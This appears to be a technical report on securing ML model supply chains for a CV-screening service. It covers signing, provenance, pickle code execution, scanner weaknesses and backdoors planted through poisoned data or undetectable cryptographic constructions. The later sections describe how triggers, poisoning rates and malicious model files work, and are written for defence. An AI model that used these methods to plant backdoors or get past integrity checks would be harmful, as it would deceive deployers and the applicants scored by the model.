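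An older pair still passes because an HMAC shows only that someone with the key once approved the model. An intruder could therefore restore a version with a known backdoor. The separate store in the four-step procedure prevents this without extra cryptography, because the service compares the file with the digest marked as current, and an old model has a different digest. A separate store is therefore the better choice when the company runs the service itself. If an employer ran the model on its own machines, often without a connection to the company, the record would need an authenticated version number, and the software would have to store the highest number it had accepted.

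### One manifest for many files

The 200 MiB file can't score an application by itself, so the company needs digests for the other model artefacts too. Checking each file separately isn't enough. If versions 6 and 7 of the model are both approved but use different preprocessing code, an intruder could combine the weights from version 7 with the code from version 6. Every file would match an approved digest, even though nobody had tested the combination.

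CoSAI therefore recommends a single manifest for the whole model, with a digest for each file. The company puts the manifest into a standard form, for example by sorting the file names and fixing the spacing, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes. It then hashes the manifest to get a root digest. Changing any file changes its digest, and therefore the manifest and the root digest. The two reviewers can approve a complete version of the screening model by approving its root digest, a single 64-character value.

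At start-up, the service checks the manifest against the approved root digest, and then each file against the manifest. Every file it uses has to match. The service also has to reject files that the manifest doesn't list, because checking only the listed files would miss an extra configuration file that overrides the approved one.

Hashing each file separately, instead of computing one hash of everything, lets several processors work at the same time and shows an engineer investigating a mismatch which file changed. For extremely large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions separately. The usual way to combine the resulting digests is a Merkle tree, in which the program joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one digest remains. If the screening model were split into 200 portions of 1 MiB, the tree would have eight levels above the portion digests, so after a change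 to one portion the program would need to rehash only that portion and eight short pairs of digests.

A Merkle tree gives a different digest from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, and the digest depends on the size of the portions the file is split into. The manifest has to record both the method and the portion size, or a correct file could fail the check. Modelstamp also reads files in portions, 1 MiB at a time, but only to save memory, and it produces an ordinary SHA-256 digest.

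### What the manifest must cover

The manifest should cover everything that can change a prediction. For the screening model, this includes at least six things:

| Model artefact | What an undetected change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Replace the model with one that nobody reviewed |
| Preprocessing code | Ignore a qualification or misread a date |
| Feature order | Apply each weight to the wrong number |
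| Thresholds | Change who goes into the unread pile |
| Other configuration | Send one country's applications to an old model |
| Library versions | Change how the same code calculates a score |

Feature order is easy to forget because it is often just a list of column names. Suppose a model starts at 40 points, adds 3 for each year of experience and subtracts 2 for each previous job. An applicant with ten years' experience and two previous jobs gets 40 + 30 − 4 = 66. If someone swaps the two column names, the service treats the applicant as having two years' experience and ten previous jobs, and the score falls to 40 + 6 − 20 = 26. The weights haven't changed, and the program reports no error because both inputs are still valid numbers.

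Changing a threshold can do as much damage without affecting any score. Suppose the screening company's configuration file has a separate threshold for each of its four countries, all set to 60, and the manifest covers only the weights. An insider raises one country's threshold to 75. If that country sends 5,000 applications a day and a fifth of them score from 60 to 74, another 1,000 people a day go to the unread pile. An applicant who scores 72 would go to the unread pile there but to the main list in the other three countries. The weights would pass every hash check, and since the change affects only 2% of all applications, the company's overall figures would barely change.

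Language models have a similar gap. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, found that if only some of a deployed model's files are signed, attackers can still manipulate its runtime behaviour through the unsigned code and configuration around it. Signing all the files prevents manipulation by this route.

Companies leave thresholds out of the manifest partly because they change thresholds more often than weights, and each change to a listed file requires a new approval. Keeping thresholds in a separate small file makes these approvals manageable, because reviewers can see that only one digest differs from the last version and read the few lines that changed.

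Library versions are harder to cover because libraries are part of the machine's software environment and may change while the model's files stay the same. Modelstamp records the versions of Python and certain packages when it saves a model, then compares them with the versions on the machine about to load the model. Dhekne tested this with 14 pairs of environments. Ten pairs differed in a package that Modelstamp treats as relevant to the model, such as scikit-learn or NumPy, and four had no relevant difference. Modelstamp reported the right packages in all 14 cases, including one where six unrelated packages had changed at the same time.

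The perfect result comes from a narrow test. Modelstamp tracks nine packages, which don't include PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main frameworks for neural networks. It also uses the type of model to determine which package changes are relevant. A change to pandas, a library for handling tables, counted as irrelevant in the tests, but it would matter a lot if the screening company used pandas to turn CVs into numbers. By default, Modelstamp only warns about a changed environment and then loads the model. A company that controls its own servers should choose the stricter setting, which stops the load, because it has no good reason to run a reviewed model with unreviewed libraries.

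A version number is also much weaker evidence than a digest, because an attacker could alter a library without changing its version number, and Modelstamp's comparison would find no difference. The company can avoid this by packaging the libraries with the model in one fixed image of the software environment and including the image's digest in the manifest.

### How long the checks take

Dhekne timed Modelstamp's file check, without loading the model, on files of three sizes. The median was 0.032 seconds for 10 MiB, 0.326 seconds for 100 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB. The check ran at about 307 MiB a second on the two larger files, so it should take about 0.65 seconds on the 200 MiB screening model. Each median comes from only three runs, with the file already in the computer's memory cache, so a slow disk or network connection would add to the time.

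The check takes 0.65 seconds, so there is no performance reason to skip it when the service starts. Repeating it before every prediction would be wasteful, because 50,000 checks a day would take about nine hours of processor time. Checking the stored file every hour would take each machine about 16 seconds a day and would reveal a replaced file before the next restart. The hourly check wouldn't detect a change to the model already loaded in memory.

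Speed becomes a constraint with much larger models. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that a CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their system, also called Sentry, hashes models on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run them. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. Hashing on the GPU also suits systems that load a model from storage straight into GPU memory, where a check on the CPU would require an extra copy.

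Gan and Ghodsi tested five models with between 60 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Their best Merkle tree design, which hashes the weights in place in memory, was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on the ordinary processor, with the largest gain for SHA-3. Across all the designs, SHA-256 gained only between 1.1 and 30 times, because modern processors have special instructions for it. For GPT2-XL, a design that first copied the weights into one continuous block needed another 8,623 MB of memory, while hashing in place needed 54 MB. Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer, which lets a company confirm that retraining changed only the intended layers.

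The screening model doesn't need this, since a GPU could save it only a fraction of a second at start-up. Sentry's method for training data is more relevant to the company, which shuffles its stored applications before training and so would change an ordinary hash. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which hashes each record separately and adds up the results, so the total is the same in any order. After deleting an applicant's record, the company would subtract that record's hash from the total instead of hashing a whole year's applications again. Sentry can also keep a separate total for each source, which would help show which employer's data had changed. Gan and Ghodsi found that authentication time rose by only 15% with up to 128 sources, but they didn't test as many as the company's 2,000.

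Sentry's complete data pipeline ran up to 27 times faster than the ordinary version on a set of 50,000 images and up to 10 times faster on 40,000 pieces of text. Some of that gain came from moving other work, such as resizing images, to the GPU. When Sentry checks data as it loads, it can't compare the total with the approved digest until it has read every record. By then the model has already trained on any altered records, and the company would have to discard that training run. To avoid this, the company could take the time to check the whole dataset before training starts.

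## Signing models and recording how they were made

The screening company's servers can compare a model with the approved digest in a separate store, but an employer that runs the model on its own machines, or an auditor who receives a copy three years later, can't access that store. A digital signature lets them check their copy because it binds the manifest to an identity.

The signer has a private key, sk, and a public key, pk. If M is the manifest, then:

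σ = Sign(sk, M)

Verify(pk, M, σ) = accept or reject

Only someone with sk can feasibly compute a σ that passes, but anyone can check it with pk.

A public key doesn't show who owns it, so the verifier usually relies on a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular person, company or program.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard format for model signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature goes in a separate file, so a company can sign a model in any format without changing it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the main OMS tool, describes how the layers of that file fit together. From the inside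 out, they are:

1. The manifest lists each file's path and digest.
2. An in-toto statement turns the list into a claim. In-toto is an open format for claims about software. The statement has a subject, which identifies the model, and a predicate, which holds what the signer is claiming about it.
3. A signing envelope, in a format called DSSE, holds the statement, a label for its type, and the signature.
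4. A Sigstore bundle holds the envelope and whatever the verifier needs to check it, such as a certificate.

The signature covers more than the statement. If t is the type label and m is the statement, DSSE signs

"DSSEv1" ‖ len(t) ‖ t ‖ len(m) ‖ m

with a space between the parts. Including the type prevents an attacker from passing off a signed statement as some other kind of document. Including the lengths prevents them from moving the boundary between the label and the statement.

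CoSAI recommends checking the signer's identity before checking the files. The identity matters because anyone can make a valid signature. If an attacker replaces the screening model and signs the replacement from their own account, the signature is valid and every file matches the manifest, but the name on the certificate is wrong. The OMS tool has default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification, because only the verifier knows whose signature to expect.

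For the screening model, the serving process could check a signature in four steps:

1. Confirm that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that it names the company's training workflow, running the approved branch of the code.
2. Check the signature on the envelope.
3. Hash the files and compare them with the signed list.
4. Apply any other rules the company has set, such as a ban on pickle files.

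A signature from the training workflow shows where the model came from, but not that the two reviewers approved it. The release program should add its own signature after both approvals, and the serving process should require both signatures. CoSAI also considers it worthwhile to sign both at the end of training and at publication.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

The traditional method is to keep one signing key for years. It works without an internet connection and makes nothing public, but the company has to keep the key secret the whole time. A thief who copies the key can sign malicious models on their own computer, and the company will have no record of them. When the company finds out and revokes the key, users also have reason to doubt its genuine models unless it can prove when it signed them. A hardware device that signs without releasing the key prevents copying,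 but an intruder on the machine attached to it can still use it to sign malicious models.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training job proves its identity to a certificate authority with a token from the platform that runs it. It receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model (ten minutes on the public service), signs with a new key, and then discards the key. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log whose existing entries can't be changed. A verifier can later confirm that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so the signature remains valid after the certificate expires.

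A key stolen the next day is useless, because any new signature would be dated after the certificate expired. But an attacker who takes over the training workflow can request genuine certificates under its identity, and the only sign may be an unexpected entry in the log. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. The screening company could run a daily program that compares the log with its list of approved releases.

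The log reveals a rogue insider's signature only after the insider has made it, and the company's software could accept the model in the meantime. Sigstore therefore overstates the protection when it writes that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. If the insider gets malicious code into the approved workflow, the log entry will look like one for any other release.

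| Event | Long-lived key | Short-lived certificate and public log |
|---|---|---|
| The signing key leaks | The thief can sign until the company revokes the key | The key is useless once the certificate expires |
| A thief takes over the training workflow | The thief can sign if the workflow has access to the key | The thief can sign, but leaves public entries |
| An insider signs a rogue model | There may be no record | There is a record, but someone has to notice it |
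| An outsider studies the company | The outsider learns nothing from the signing system | The outsider can see who signed and when |

The last row matters to a private firm because log entries can reveal information about its work. According to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), the signing tool submits the artefact's hash, the certificate and some extra data to the log. The model stays private, but the certificate can contain an employee's email address or the name of an internal code repository, and the dates reveal how often the company releases models. A competitor who saw three releases in one afternoon would suspect that something had gone wrong. The company can't delete log entries, so it should sign with a program's identity rather than an employee's and choose a repository name that reveals nothing confidential.

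The OMS tool also works with a private Sigstore system, which keeps this information inside the company. But the company then runs both the certificate authority and the log. An administrator who controlled both could issue a false certificate and hide the evidence, and outsiders would have to trust the company that this hadn't happened. A private system is probably the better choice for a model that never leaves the company's servers. If employers run the model themselves, the public log gives them an independent check.

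### Claims about how a model was made

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. In an integrity claim, the signer gives the model's digest. In a provenance claim, the signer states that model X was the output of process P from inputs I. In a property claim, the signer states that the model has some other property, such as a particular score on a test. Each claim includes the signer's identity. The signer may be wrong or lying, but can't easily deny having made the claim, and a verifier who finds that a claim is false can stop trusting that signer.

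The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, shows why integrity claims aren't enough. The intruders altered SolarWinds' software while the company was building it, and the company then signed the result in the normal way, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. CoSAI mentions the attack as an example of a leaked signing key, but the company's own build process did the signing, so a short-lived certificate wouldn't have helped. To detect this kind of attack, a verifier needs evidence of what went into the build.

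SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification for such evidence. Google (2023) described it as a way to give signatures more meaning. A provenance record for version 7 of the screening model, with SLSA's names for the fields and shortened digests, could look like this:

| Field | Entry | How an investigator could use it |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Root digest 5e1c…90ab | Match the record to the deployed model |
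| buildType | Screening-model training, format 2 | Know how to interpret the other fields |
| externalParameters | Branch "main", all four countries, random seed 4127 | Spot a run with unusual settings |
| resolvedDependencies: code | Commit 9f3e…17d2 | Read the exact code that ran |
| resolvedDependencies: data | Applications 71b0…c3e8, labels e4a6…082f | Find the exact data snapshots |
| resolvedDependencies: libraries | Software image 0d95…b671 | Check for a compromised component |
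| builder | Isolated training platform | Decide whether to trust the record |
| startedOn, finishedOn | 2 December 2026, 01:10 and 04:35 UTC | Compare with access logs |

The training platform signs the whole record. If the company later learns that an employer had been inventing interview results, it can search these records for every model trained on the affected snapshots. Without the records, it would have to guess which models were affected from dates and file names.

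The record is useful only if an attacker can't write a false one, and SLSA's build levels measure how hard that would be:

- At level 1, a provenance record exists. It can reveal honest mistakes, but it may be unsigned and is easy to forge.
- At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, so altering it afterwards would break the signature.
- At level 3, the platform also isolates each run from the others and keeps the signing key away from the code it runs.

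For model training, the last requirement is the most important. If a training job signs its own provenance, a malicious library inside the job can use the same key to sign a false record. At level 3, the platform signs from outside the job and records which code and data it supplied to the job. PyTorch's reused build machines would have failed this level because they exposed release credentials to contributors' code.

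Independent parties can sometimes also check an ordinary program by rebuilding it from source and confirming that they get an identical file. This check is often unavailable for models, because training on GPUs often gives slightly different weights each time, even from the same code, data and random seed. An auditor who repeated the run could get a different digest even if nobody had done anything wrong, and would then have to compare the two models' behaviour or trust the platform.

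ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion of the format, points out that an OMS signature, SLSA provenance and a list of the model's components can all be in-toto statements with different predicates. The company can therefore keep them as separate claims about one root digest. An outside auditor could add a signed test result years later without touching the original signature.

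Converting a model to another format produces a file with new digests, so the original signature no longer matches. CoSAI says the producer must sign again after retraining, fine-tuning or quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. A provenance record for the conversion can link the new file to the signed original by listing the original as its input.

CoSAI has its own three maturity levels for an organization's use of signatures. At level 1, basic artefact integrity, the screening company would sign each model as a sealed package. At level 2, signature chaining and lineage, it would link that signature to signed versions of the model's dependencies. At level 3, it would add structured claims about the training process, the model's properties and its compliance status, and a program would check them against the company's rules before deployment. This scale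 measures something different from SLSA's, so a company could meet CoSAI's level 3 with provenance that its training jobs sign themselves, which wouldn't meet SLSA's level 3.

### Checking signatures at deployment

A signature protects a model only if someone checks it. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when a model is uploaded, when it is selected for deployment, and when it is used to build another model. Arif and colleagues found that open model hubs rarely sign a complete release, including its code and configuration, because people treat those files as editable.

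*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) explains why the signature check is often missing when a model is deployed. The paper examines KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. KServe runs on Kubernetes, software that starts and manages programs across many machines. Kubernetes can check the signature on a program's container image, the package that holds the program and its libraries, before it starts the program. But KServe usually downloads the model separately, after that check, from an address whose contents can change, so the check covers the serving software but not the model.

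Kliukovkin compared three ways of delivering a model. The platform can download it from object storage each time, package it as an image and mount it directly, or run that image as a helper program beside the server. The test models were 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of language models with roughly 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each was a tiny working model padded with random data, because the experiment measured delivery, not prediction. The table gives the median seconds until the first prediction over ten runs, or five for the largest size.

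| Size | Mounted image, first start | Mounted image, later starts | Object storage, first start | Object storage, later starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 38.6 | 11.5 | 39.6 | 30.0 |
| 14 GB | 443.4 | 11.4 | 137.8 | 128.4 |
| 140 GB | 4,585.5 | 11.7 | 2,318.8 | 2,441.6 |

At 140 GB, a mounted image took about twice as long on the first start because the machine wrote the data to disk and then unpacked it. Later starts were 208 times faster because the machine kept a copy. The helper program was then about four seconds slower than the mounted image. These tests used one machine and a local network, so the ratios are more informative than the times.

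The mounted image also has a security advantage because its address appears in the deployment settings and can include a digest, which lets Kubernetes tie its approval to the exact files it will mount. Existing signature checkers still need custom configuration to find that address. If the model is downloaded separately, a checker that runs before the download cannot tie approval to the exact files, however it is configured.

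A Sigstore tool, which Red Hat distributes, adds a signature check to chosen programs on Kubernetes. It works on files already in place and does not take account of KServe's download settings or policies, so someone has to set it up for each program that needs it. Kliukovkin therefore describes checking at the serving end as still manual, and proposed building it into the KServe component that downloads the model. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when the study came out. Kliukovkin has an interest in both the proposal and KServe's code for mounting images, having written them, but published the data and test programs.

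Hashing adds little time, even for very large models, if the platform does it during the download. For the 140 GB model, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading the model again afterwards to hash it added 53.4%. The study didn't measure how long it takes to check the signature itself. That time doesn't depend on the size of the model, but the check may require a network connection.

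Under the proposal, a missing signature or a crashed verifier has to block the model just as a bad signature does, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. A setting that only warns can help during a transition, but Kliukovkin says it shouldn't count as a security control. The verifier should also require the expected model name and version, to keep out older signed models.

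If the serving program crashes and restarts by itself, Kubernetes doesn't repeat the download step, so the program may reload files that another program has changed since the check. The screening company's serving process would detect the change because it checks the files itself before every load.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA signs the models with its own private key in the OMS format, and customers check them with a public certificate and the open-source tool. NVIDIA says NGC was the first major model hub to offer signatures.

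The arrangement has two weaknesses. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover tampering between training and signing. NVIDIA also tells customers to download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model, so an intruder who controlled the service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Customers can guard against this by saving a copy of the certificate and investigating if the catalogue's version changes unexpectedly.

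Signing is spreading faster in ordinary software than for models. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* reports that Homebrew adopted Sigstore's signed claims in May 2024, the Python Package Index in November 2024 and Maven Central in January 2025. These services distribute much of the software that models depend on, so the screening company can check some of its libraries even though few publishers sign models. Red Hat, one of the newer adopters of model signing, supplies checking tools rather than a model catalogue. The OMS tool's developers still labelled its October 2025 release as alpha software.

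### Keeping signatures valid for ten years

The EU AI Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years, so a signature made in 2026 may still need to be verified in 2036. An expired certificate is manageable if a trustworthy record shows that the signature was made before the certificate expired. A broken signature algorithm is worse, because anyone who could work out the private key from the public one could sign a malicious model and claim that it dated from 2026.

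Nobody outside a small group knows whether the unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 already threaten model signatures. US agencies said on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Providers can still prepare in case their signatures are unsafe.

**Trusted timestamps** prove that a signature existed by a certain date. The company sends a hash of the signature σ to an independent timestamp authority, which adds the time *t* and signs both:

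T = Sign(sk_TSA, H(σ) ‖ t)

If someone breaks the company's signature algorithm in 2031, a timestamp from 2026 still distinguishes the genuine signature from later forgeries, provided the timestamp authority's algorithm is still secure. Before the authority's algorithm weakens, the company needs a new timestamp that uses a stronger algorithm and covers the manifest, the old signature and the old timestamp. Repeating this as necessary creates a chain back to 2026. A renewal made after the old timestamp's algorithm is broken is worthless, because a forger could have made everything it covers.

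**Re-signing** means signing the same model again with a new algorithm. The company should first check the old signature and hash the files again, or it might sign a model that someone has swapped. A signature made in 2031 shows only that the company vouched for the model in 2031, so the company also has to keep the old signature and its timestamps. It needs to keep the model files too, in case the hash function has to change. At one 200 MiB version a month, ten years of models take up about 23 GiB, which costs very little to store.

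**Post-quantum signatures** use mathematics that should resist quantum computers. In a statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Sigstore (2025) compares two of them, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions and has very short keys, but its signatures are around 10 kilobytes. Sigstore chose to support ML-DSA first because its signatures are smaller.

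Post-quantum signatures are still much larger than today's. Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, gives 70 to 72 bytes for a signature with Sigstore's usual algorithm and 3,309 or 4,627 bytes for two versions of ML-DSA. Conner tested three ways to add ML-DSA to Sigstore. The simplest puts a second signature on log entries and increases the bundle from about 6.5 to 16.9 KB. It makes tampering with the log detectable, but a forger could still create false certificates. Putting a second signature in each certificate as well prevents this, but increases the bundle to 43.6 KB. Signing certificates in batches reduces it to 15.1 KB, but every user would have to update their software and signers would have to wait for a batch to fill.

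Even the largest bundle is only 0.02% of the size of the screening model, so the extra storage is a problem for the log's operators, not the company. More seriously, none of the three designs changes the signature on the model itself. To change that signature, the signer also needs a post-quantum key.

New algorithms can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. Signing each model with both an established algorithm and a standardized post-quantum one is therefore sensible, because a forger would have to break both. The verifier has to require both signatures, since otherwise an attacker could remove the stronger one and forge the weaker.

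The verifier's own settings should also determine which algorithms it accepts. Trail of Bits describes login-token software that read the choice of algorithm from the token itself. Some of it accepted "none" as the algorithm, so anyone could forge a token. Sigstore now offers fixed combinations of signature and hash functions, and the operator of its log can restrict which ones are accepted.

The official timetable for replacing today's signature algorithms is getting shorter. A 2024 NIST draft proposed deprecating them by 2030 and disallowing them by 2035, but in its December statement NIST told organizations to accelerate "aggressively". Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The screening company doesn't have to match that date for everything, but it should add timestamps and second signatures to its existing models now, because neither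 can protect an old signature if added after someone can forge it.

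## What a matching hash does not show

A matching digest and a valid signature show that a model file is the one the reviewers approved, not that it is safe or correct. As Dhekne notes, a model that is malicious when first saved will still pass later verification.

A harmful file may compromise the computer that loads it, or it may load normally and contain a model that someone corrupted during training. The company needs different checks for each case.

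### How loading a model can run code

Many Python programs save models with pickle, or with joblib, which is built on pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Most of the instructions create numbers, text and lists, but some import a function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file, because Python can rebuild some objects only by running a function. By default, Python doesn't restrict which function the file can name, so a malicious file can run system commands as it loads, before the program has a model to test.

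The screening company's reviewers would be at risk first. Someone who stole the training job's credential could submit a malicious candidate model, and a reviewer who loaded it for testing would run the attacker's code.

Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle models in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure includes older repositories, so the two don't measure a trend, but they suggest that most publishers of new models now choose other formats.

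Few of these files are malicious. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months. It also cites a count of 51,700 models with "unsafe or suspicious" issues, but that probably includes many false alarms. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found that all 21 were harmless.

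### Safer formats and restricted loaders

The simplest protection is to use a format that has no instruction for calling arbitrary functions.

| Format | What the file contains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib | Instructions for rebuilding almost any Python object | Can run any code on loading |
| Safetensors | Weights only | The model's code has to come from somewhere else |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of operations from a limited list | Many scikit-learn models can't be converted |
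| skops | A description of a scikit-learn model | Users must decide which unfamiliar components to trust |
| XGBoost's JSON format | The finished trees | Leaves out some training settings |

If the screening model uses XGBoost, a library that combines many decision trees, the company should save it as JSON. The serving process doesn't need the training settings that the JSON file leaves out. Saving the trees in a safe format does not secure the code that turns CVs into numbers.

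A company that has to load pickle files can use a restricted loader, which permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that this loader would refuse at least one model in 15.4% of them. Some library developers have responded by switching the restriction off.

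Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, instead makes a separate list for each library by analysing which functions its models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Rejecting a fifth of harmless models would annoy the users of a public site, but a company with one model can test beforehand whether it loads.

Safer formats can have flaws too. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in skops and in Keras, a neural network library with a "safe mode" for loading models. Each let a model file run arbitrary code. Both libraries describe models in JSON, which contains only data, but their loaders turned that data into working Python objects without enough checks. OSV's *CVE-2025-54413*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity of one of the skops flaws at 8.7 out of 10. The developers have fixed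 all six, but the fixes protect only users who update.

Google's security team told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The name may lead users to expect more protection. In a small survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on.

### What scanners miss

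A scanner looks for suspicious instructions in a model file without loading it. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 92 malicious and 959 harmless pickle-based models. The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could analyse.

| Scanner | Files analysed | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
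| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

ModelScan called seven malicious files safe and failed to analyse about nine more, so it caught roughly 76 of the 92, or 83%. PickleScan's 0% figure also leaves out malicious files that it couldn't analyse. If the screening company used PickleScan on 200 harmless files from suppliers, it could expect about 57 false alarms, and employees who see that many tend to stop investigating them.

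DITTO did much better, but its developers also assembled the test set. It uses a language model to judge whether suspicious instructions have an innocent purpose, and its results depend on which model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a scanner's accuracy can be. All of ModelScan's verdicts were correct, but it returned one for only 67 of 135 groups of artificial test files. It returned none for 48 of the 70 malicious groups. Another scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all 70 malicious groups but also 60 of the 65 harmless ones.

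A company should therefore treat a scan without a verdict as a failed scan. With permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test files to Hugging Face that exploited two of the skops flaws. None of the site's scanners supported the format, but the site labelled both files "Safe".

### Backdoors in tabular models

Scanners look for dangerous instructions, so they can't find a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned data. Much backdoor research uses images, but Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, tested backdoors on tabular data, including with XGBoost. They added a trigger, a particular change to the values in a row, to 1% of the data and gave those rows the label they wanted. They designed the trigger using a different kind of model, so they didn't need to know anything about the XGBoost model they attacked.

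One dataset contained census records, used to predict people's income. An unpoisoned XGBoost model was right 85.2% of the time, and the poisoned models 85.1% or 85.4%, depending on which answer the attacker wanted. When the researchers added the trigger to new records, the poisoned models gave the attacker's answer in 99.1% and 98.5% of cases. On bank marketing data, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point and the trigger worked in 93.6% and 95.2% of cases.

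The attack can be simple. With 2% of the census data poisoned, a trigger made of random values worked on XGBoost in 99.98% of cases. The researchers tried two standard defences, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, against CatBack attacks, and neither detected any of them.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares backdoors with label flipping on two sets of small images. Label flipping visibly reduced accuracy, while the backdoors worked in at least 96.7% of cases and reduced accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points.

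For the screening model, 1% of a year's applications is about 180,000, the number that 20 average employers send. The attacker would also have to control the labels. A very large employer could do that by reporting false hires, and an insider could do it by getting past the approval rule for label changes. The experiments don't show that 1% is the minimum, so the company shouldn't assume that a smaller employer is harmless.

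### Backdoors that no feasible test can detect

Better tests can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their hypothetical example, a bank pays another company to train its loan model. The company keeps a secret key and sells applicants small changes to their applications, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

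Let h be a model from honest training, which answers +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The dishonest trainer produces a model h̃ and a key k. With k, the trainer can change any input x into a nearby input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. Whether a backdoor can be undetectable depends on what the examiner can see.

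If the examiner can only submit inputs and read the answers, a trainer can put an undetectable backdoor in any model. The trainer adds a routine that treats part of the input as a digital signature and reverses the answer when the signature is valid. An examiner without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the routine. The proof depends only on the existence of one-way functions, which nearly all cryptography requires. An examiner who could read the model's code might still find the routine, because this method doesn't hide it there.

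A stronger result covers examiners who can see the training data and every weight, but it applies to far fewer models. The main example is a simple network of the form

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer chooses vectors that look random but make gᵢ · k almost always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. Distinguishing these vectors from honest ones is as hard as certain lattice problems that much of post-quantum cryptography also relies on.

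*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this stronger proof covers only networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. The proof therefore doesn't show whether an examiner who had the whole file of an XGBoost model could find a backdoor hidden in it.

Later research has made the threat more practical in some ways and less serious in others. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the lattice-based backdoor with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored and clean models (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extended undetectable backdoors to some deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training (*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). Even an examiner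 with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether such a network had a backdoor.

But Bogdanov and colleagues report a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based design. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that are more effective than the backdoor, so the key gives the dishonest trainer no special power.

Another response is to remove a backdoor without finding it, much as people wash their hands without looking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that this is possible when the correct answers follow certain simple patterns. For example, if they follow a linear function f with no constant term, then for any u

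f(x) = f(x − u) + f(u)

To avoid a wrong answer that the attacker may have planted at x, the defender can query the model at two random points and add the outputs. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs probably won't affect either point. The full method chooses points that resemble ordinary inputs and combines several results.

The proofs cover answers close to linear functions, polynomials and some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. Hiring decisions probably don't follow such a simple rule, so the screening company can't rely on this defence.

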